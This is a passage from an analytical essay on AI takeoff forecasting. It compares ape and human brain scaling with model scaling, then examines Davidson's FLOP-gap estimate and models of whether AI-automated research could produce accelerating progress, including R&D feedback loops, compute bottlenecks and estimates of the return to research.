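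A small improvement in these skills could have large effects. Suppose a skill passes from one learner to the next, and each copies it correctly with probability q. On average, the first failure comes at learner 1/(1 − q), which is the 10th learner at 90 percent accuracy, the 20th at 95 percent and the 100th at 99 percent. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that suggest culture becomes exponentially more useful as copying gets more accurate. A somewhat larger brain might have led to vastly greater achievements by making people slightly better at learning from others. If so, brain size mattered a great deal, but the benefit came mostly from the growing stock of knowledge and would not have appeared in a test of one person alone.

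Culture can't explain everything either. Yudkowsky imagined chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and thought they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The nearest real experiment is teaching some apes human sign or symbol systems. Schoenemann describes a test in which a researcher trains primates to choose one of two objects for a reward, then switches the reward to the other object. A group of language-trained apes adapted best, ahead of gorillas. Human teaching may have made them more flexible learners, but it didn't bring them anywhere near human abilities. Our achievements evidently required both a human brain and a human culture, so we can't divide the credit exactly between them.

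Language models begin with the written record. A small model and a large one can train on the same text, so tripling a model's size cannot repeat our ancestors' transition from almost no accumulated knowledge to a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that people may be only slightly past the point at which knowledge starts to accumulate. People cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, but AI systems might be able to. He also recognized that the first small amount of sharing might have brought most of the benefit. Either way, gains from sharing skills would come from using hardware to run many connected systems rather than to make one system larger.

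In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects to a related argument that does not depend on brain size. The argument is that evolution slowly built human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could have added them, so AI training will eventually produce systems that do the same. Like Christiano, Pope thinks the human case is a poor model of AI training.

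### What changes when the hardware is a computer

A brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, both store what it has learned and carry out its processing. Enlarging a brain therefore increases its memory and its computing rate together. The closest equivalent in AI is adding parameters to an ordinary neural network, which then stores more and performs more calculations for each token. But developers can also increase memory or computation separately. Mixture-of-experts models add parameters with little extra calculation per token, while longer thinking adds calculation without adding parameters. The comparison between apes and humans is therefore relevant mainly to larger models, and much less to faster chips or longer thinking.

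Brains and AI models also differ in how much extra experience comes with extra size. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) estimates that human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, but that humans have only one to two times as long to learn. AI developers who triple a model's size can also triple its training data, as Hoffmann's rule recommends. For a model like Chinchilla, Hoffmann's formula implies that tripling the parameters alone gives a little over a third of the reduction in loss from tripling both. Machines might therefore gain more than brains did from the same increase in size, as long as developers have enough useful data.

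Food supply and the dangers of childbirth also limited brain size. If brain tissue kept using energy at its present rate, a person with a brain twice as large would need about 20 percent more energy every day, even in a famine. Childbirth places no limit on the size of machines. We cannot assume that intelligence stops improving at the size of a human brain just because evolution stopped there. But large models have running costs too. Tripling the parameters roughly triples the computation needed for every answer, and the owner has to find customers who will pay for it.

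Finally, evolution changed the brain's design as the brain grew. If every neuron connected directly to every other, tripling the neurons would multiply the connections by nine. Schoenemann explains that larger brains don't stay this connected. Their regions work more independently and specialize, so rodents have 5 to 8 visual areas while primates have 20 to 30. By one formula, a chimpanzee-sized brain should have about 100 distinct cortical areas and a human-sized one about 150.

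A brain with 150 areas has only one and a half times as many as a brain with 100, but it allows 2^50, or about a quadrillion, times as many combinations of areas. If each concept corresponds to a particular combination, the number of possible concepts could grow by the same factor. Schoenemann warns against treating this as an estimate of the difference between the species, since many combinations would not produce distinct concepts.

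Hominin brains changed in design as they grew, so the difference between apes and humans reflects much more than the effect of size. AI developers also adjust a network when they enlarge it, and they can test the adjustments on small models first. Three million years of hominin evolution is therefore best compared with a period of AI development in which both compute and methods improved, and it cannot be used to estimate the exponent for hardware alone.

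### How long a larger brain would need to learn

Gros made the comparison in the other direction, using artificial networks to suggest why human brains aren't larger. His rule that training compute grows as the square of size implies that a brain twice as large would need four times as much. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, the larger one would take 60. He added that networks often improve little for most of their training and then rapidly, so a person with the larger brain might be less capable than other people for the first 40 or 50 years. Natural selection would be unlikely to favour such a brain, however capable it eventually became.

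This calculation treats compute as if it were time. A brain with twice as many neurons, each working at the usual speed, also performs about twice as much computation per year, so it would take twice as long, or 30 years, to perform four times the computation. In board games, Neumann and Gros measured an exponent at which doubling a network takes about three times the compute. With that exponent, the brain would need 23 years.

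Chimpanzees allow a rough test. According to Davidson, they reach sexual maturity at about 7. If a brain three times as large needed nine times as long, humans would mature at 63. With the correction for processing speed, humans would need three times as long and mature at 21, much closer to Gros's figure of 15. The remaining difference could mean that human brains learn more efficiently, or that they get less experience than would be optimal under the rule for their size. It could also be uninformative, since sexual maturity is a poor measure of when a brain has finished learning.

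Data from other primates give some support to the milder version of Gros's suggestion. Schoenemann reports that the age at which females of a species mature correlates at 0.83 with the logarithm of brain weight, more strongly than it does with brain size relative to body size. A doubled brain might therefore delay adulthood by 8 to 15 years. That delay is a serious disadvantage for an animal that could die before it has children. Scaling up an AI model needn't delay the project by the same factor, because developers can spread training across more chips and every copy of the finished model starts with everything the first one learned.

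### Brain sizes in a forecast of AI

Davidson used brain-size evidence in his 2023 forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to know how much effective training compute would have to increase to go from an AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to one that could do all of them. He called this increase the effective FLOP gap.

Davidson gave two reasons why the gap might be small. Chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20 percent of human tasks even if evolution had prepared them for it, and human brains have only about three times as many synapses as theirs. Moving from 20 percent to 100 percent might therefore take a model at most three times as large. Training it on three times as much data would take about ten times the compute. He also assumed that a 10 percent larger brain is worth about 5 IQ points, so a tripled brain would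 be worth about 60. That figure is somewhat high, since 20 to 30 points per doubling implies 32 to 48 points for a tripling.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains a similar argument. If people of low ability can do a fifth of all jobs, an AI at their level could too, and the most able people have brains well under ten times the size of theirs. But the post adds that AI could already do some things that such people could not, including writing coherent essays with correct spelling.

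That objection is close to the one Davidson considered most important. Both of his brain-size arguments place chimpanzees, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, but AI systems have very uneven abilities. He expected language models to reach high scores on some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than on others, and thought that the tasks in an economy would vary even more. An AI might therefore automate a fifth of those tasks long before it could do the rest.

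Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, a thousand times the figure from the chimpanzee comparison. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, he considered a range from 10 to a billion, so the brain evidence is at the low end. Open Philanthropy's summary of the forecast calls the size of the gap "very uncertain". The forecast depends heavily on which figure is used. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow at least fivefold a year during this period. At exactly that rate, a tenfold gap would take less than a year and a half to cross, while a 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years.

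## From more capable AI to faster AI research

Davidson's forecast depends on how fast effective compute grows, and AI could change that rate. Systems that help with AI research can improve the algorithms behind their successors, which can then help more. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much research a more capable system gets done, which test scores do not measure.

### Test scores and research output

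Research consists of many tasks, so speeding up one of them has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and a better model makes coding ten times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would go about 1.7 times as fast.

Figures on how much work AI does have the same limitation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development (R&D) that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 26 percent of the work, people can complete at most 35 percent more projects.

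Direct measurements of productivity are scarce and inconsistent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. They also cite a METR survey from 2026 in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which the figure was about four times.

### A feedback loop with three steps

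Cunningham's team ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or hardware. In their model, research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, and progress accelerates if the product of the three exceeds 1:

(research effort → algorithmic efficiency) × (algorithmic efficiency → capability) × (capability → research effort) > 1

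If the product is below 1, each further 10 percent improvement in algorithms takes longer than the last, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. If it is above 1, each improvement takes less time than the last.

The first elasticity, the return to research, already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham's team assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the second elasticity, they use their ECI slope of 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise capability just as more compute does. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above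 Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham's team compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9 percent. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

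The same figures imply that the hardware exponent a in the formula p = h^a is 0.56, given a fourfold gain over 16 ECI points and 6.5 points per unit of ln compute. Doubling training compute therefore raises research productivity by about 47 percent. The ECI's arbitrary units cancel out in this calculation. If the gain were 15 percent per point, the exponent would be 1 and productivity would grow in proportion to compute. But some of the fourfold gain probably came from better tools and from staff learning to use them, rather than from more capable models, so 0.56 is probably too high.

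### The weakest inputs

The least certain input is how strongly research effort responds to capability. Cunningham's team say they have almost no evidence for it, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be only 4 percent per point. Even if people accurately reported how much faster they do their own tasks, those reports would overstate the effect on research, which also depends on experiments.

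But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the rate. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the latest rate would be 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham's team think the response has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Another calculation converts gains in capability into extra copies of a model. Older estimates of how training compute trades off against inference compute imply that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 percent more copies. The benefit to research then depends on how much of the research budget is spent on running AI. Even if one point is equivalent to 30 percent more copies, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold. No company has published its share. OpenAI reported in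 July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less.

The threshold depends on the other inputs. The table shows it with one input changed at a time, using the lower ECI slope and two of the competing estimates of algorithmic progress. The last row is only an illustration.

| Input changed | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
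|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15% |
| ECI slope of 5 instead of 6.5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year | 0.7 | 23% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year | 0.7 | 23% |

Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough. The conclusion that the loop is currently too weak therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers have not settled.

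An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by only about half, and further work on the same stage can save almost no more. Cunningham's team expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. They also think AI progress could accelerate on tasks with easily checked results, including work on algorithms, without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

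### Why many weak copies don't equal one strong researcher

The standard economic model of research adds up everyone's effort, so it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

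Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Extra copies of a model help only with tasks it can do, and people must do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a large amount of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. If L is the human workforce and α is the share of tasks AI can do, research output can never exceed

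L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation, because nobody has measured σ for AI research. The table shows the full model's results at that value, with research output given as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
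|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies makes research less than six times as productive. A system that can do 90 percent of the tasks exceeds that limit with AI labour equal to only ten times the human workforce. But with that much AI labour, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks adds nothing, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. Progress therefore needs both more capable systems and more work from each chip.

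Tadepalli's model still treats quantity as a substitute for quality within a single task. It would count a system that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at choosing them. The model can therefore represent copies that cannot do a task at all, but not copies that do it badly and cannot improve by trying more often.

Cunningham's team describe a METR experiment that suggests this second limit is also real. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors could go further, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results came from one run on one problem, so the point at which their progress stalled may not be typical.

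### Tadepalli's two conditions

According to Tadepalli, progress accelerates on fixed hardware with a fixed number of people only if two returns exceed 1. For each doubling of cumulative research input, the efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles on the same chips, and the capability return is the number of times the limit on output doubles.

The efficiency return is simpler to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (2.4-fold). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07, which is barely enough.

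For the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the length of tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much research work lies beyond a given horizon, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

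| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an acceleration, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The median capability return in the simulations was 2.01, well below the central estimate, because some ranges extended further below their central values than above them.

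The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 percent of simulations, which Tadepalli considers the more robust finding. But the capability return depends on a distribution of task lengths that Tadepalli fitted to only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks over one hour would lower the capability return to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope, unlike much research, so AI may take over real research more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

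### Experiments and the chips they need

Neither condition includes the compute used for experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, and a million AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they had the chips to test. They might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Economists describe this choice with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, and the two start with equal weight. Research effort then rises 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, but slightly less than doubles if it is 0.5.

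Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are probably substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, based on only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

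They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than a certain amount of compute. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments must grow in fixed proportions. The same data thus support opposite conclusions depending on the assumption, and Whitfill and Wu did not claim to know which version was right.

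Their weakest data are on research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year did not go to final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. If the ratio was wrong but constant, the estimated elasticities would not change. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

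The 90 percent figure measures how much compute AI research currently uses, and Cunningham's team cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. Researchers might still be able to manage with less. A company might run many experiments because nothing can replace them, or because running them costs less than hiring people to think harder about which ones to run.

The estimates change most when economists count experiments as an input to research. Tadepalli reports figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in which compute makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. With compute included, research inputs grow by 1.15 a year in natural logarithms instead of 0.86, which lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour were exactly 1, doubling labour alone would increase research effort by only about 26 percent.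 The return to extra AI labour on a fixed stock of chips would then be about 0.27, far too low for an acceleration.

Chan's team consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions. But methods that work best at large scale, such as the transformer, can look worse than they are in small experiments. Time is a separate limit, because a large training run can take three months or more, however many researchers there are.

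### If AI could do all the research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI could already do all AI research and asked whether software improvements alone would then accelerate progress. Doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

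If r is 1.2 and researchers do not duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 11 percent less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes 19 percent longer. Tadepalli collected the published estimates, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
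| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An r above 1 is compatible with Cunningham's finding that the loop is too weak today, because AI now does only part of the research. Eth and Davidson leave out the period in which AI takes over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli asks whether AI could take over those tasks fast enough, and assumes that humans always do some of the research.

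Davidson and Tom Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Their model holds the compute for experiments constant and includes a limit on how efficient software can become, so the acceleration eventually ends.

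Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, Eth and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The second condition is a strong assumption, because we know little about how much progress depends on experiments.

### Why past returns may be too high

The returns were all measured while training runs were growing. Some algorithms help more in larger runs, so part of the measured progress in algorithms came from the extra compute. Dividing all of that progress by research effort therefore overstates the return.

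The error can be large. In Gundlach's example, a company that only enlarges its training runs seems to improve its algorithms by 63 percent a year. If its research effort tripled each year, an economist would calculate a return to research of ln 1.63 / ln 3, or 0.44, even though the research had discovered nothing. If AI research accelerated on fixed hardware, this apparent progress would stop. Subtracting it from a threefold yearly improvement would lower Cunningham's return to research from 1 to 0.56 and raise the gain needed per ECI point from 15 to 28 percent.

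Most estimates probably don't contain all of this error, since they don't measure every model against an LSTM. Counting only improvements worth the same at every scale would make Tadepalli's efficiency return about 0.1, based on Gundlach's figure of 2.6-fold over eleven years for these improvements. That would be too low, because companies already have the chips for very large training runs, so a new method that works best at that size could give its full benefit immediately.
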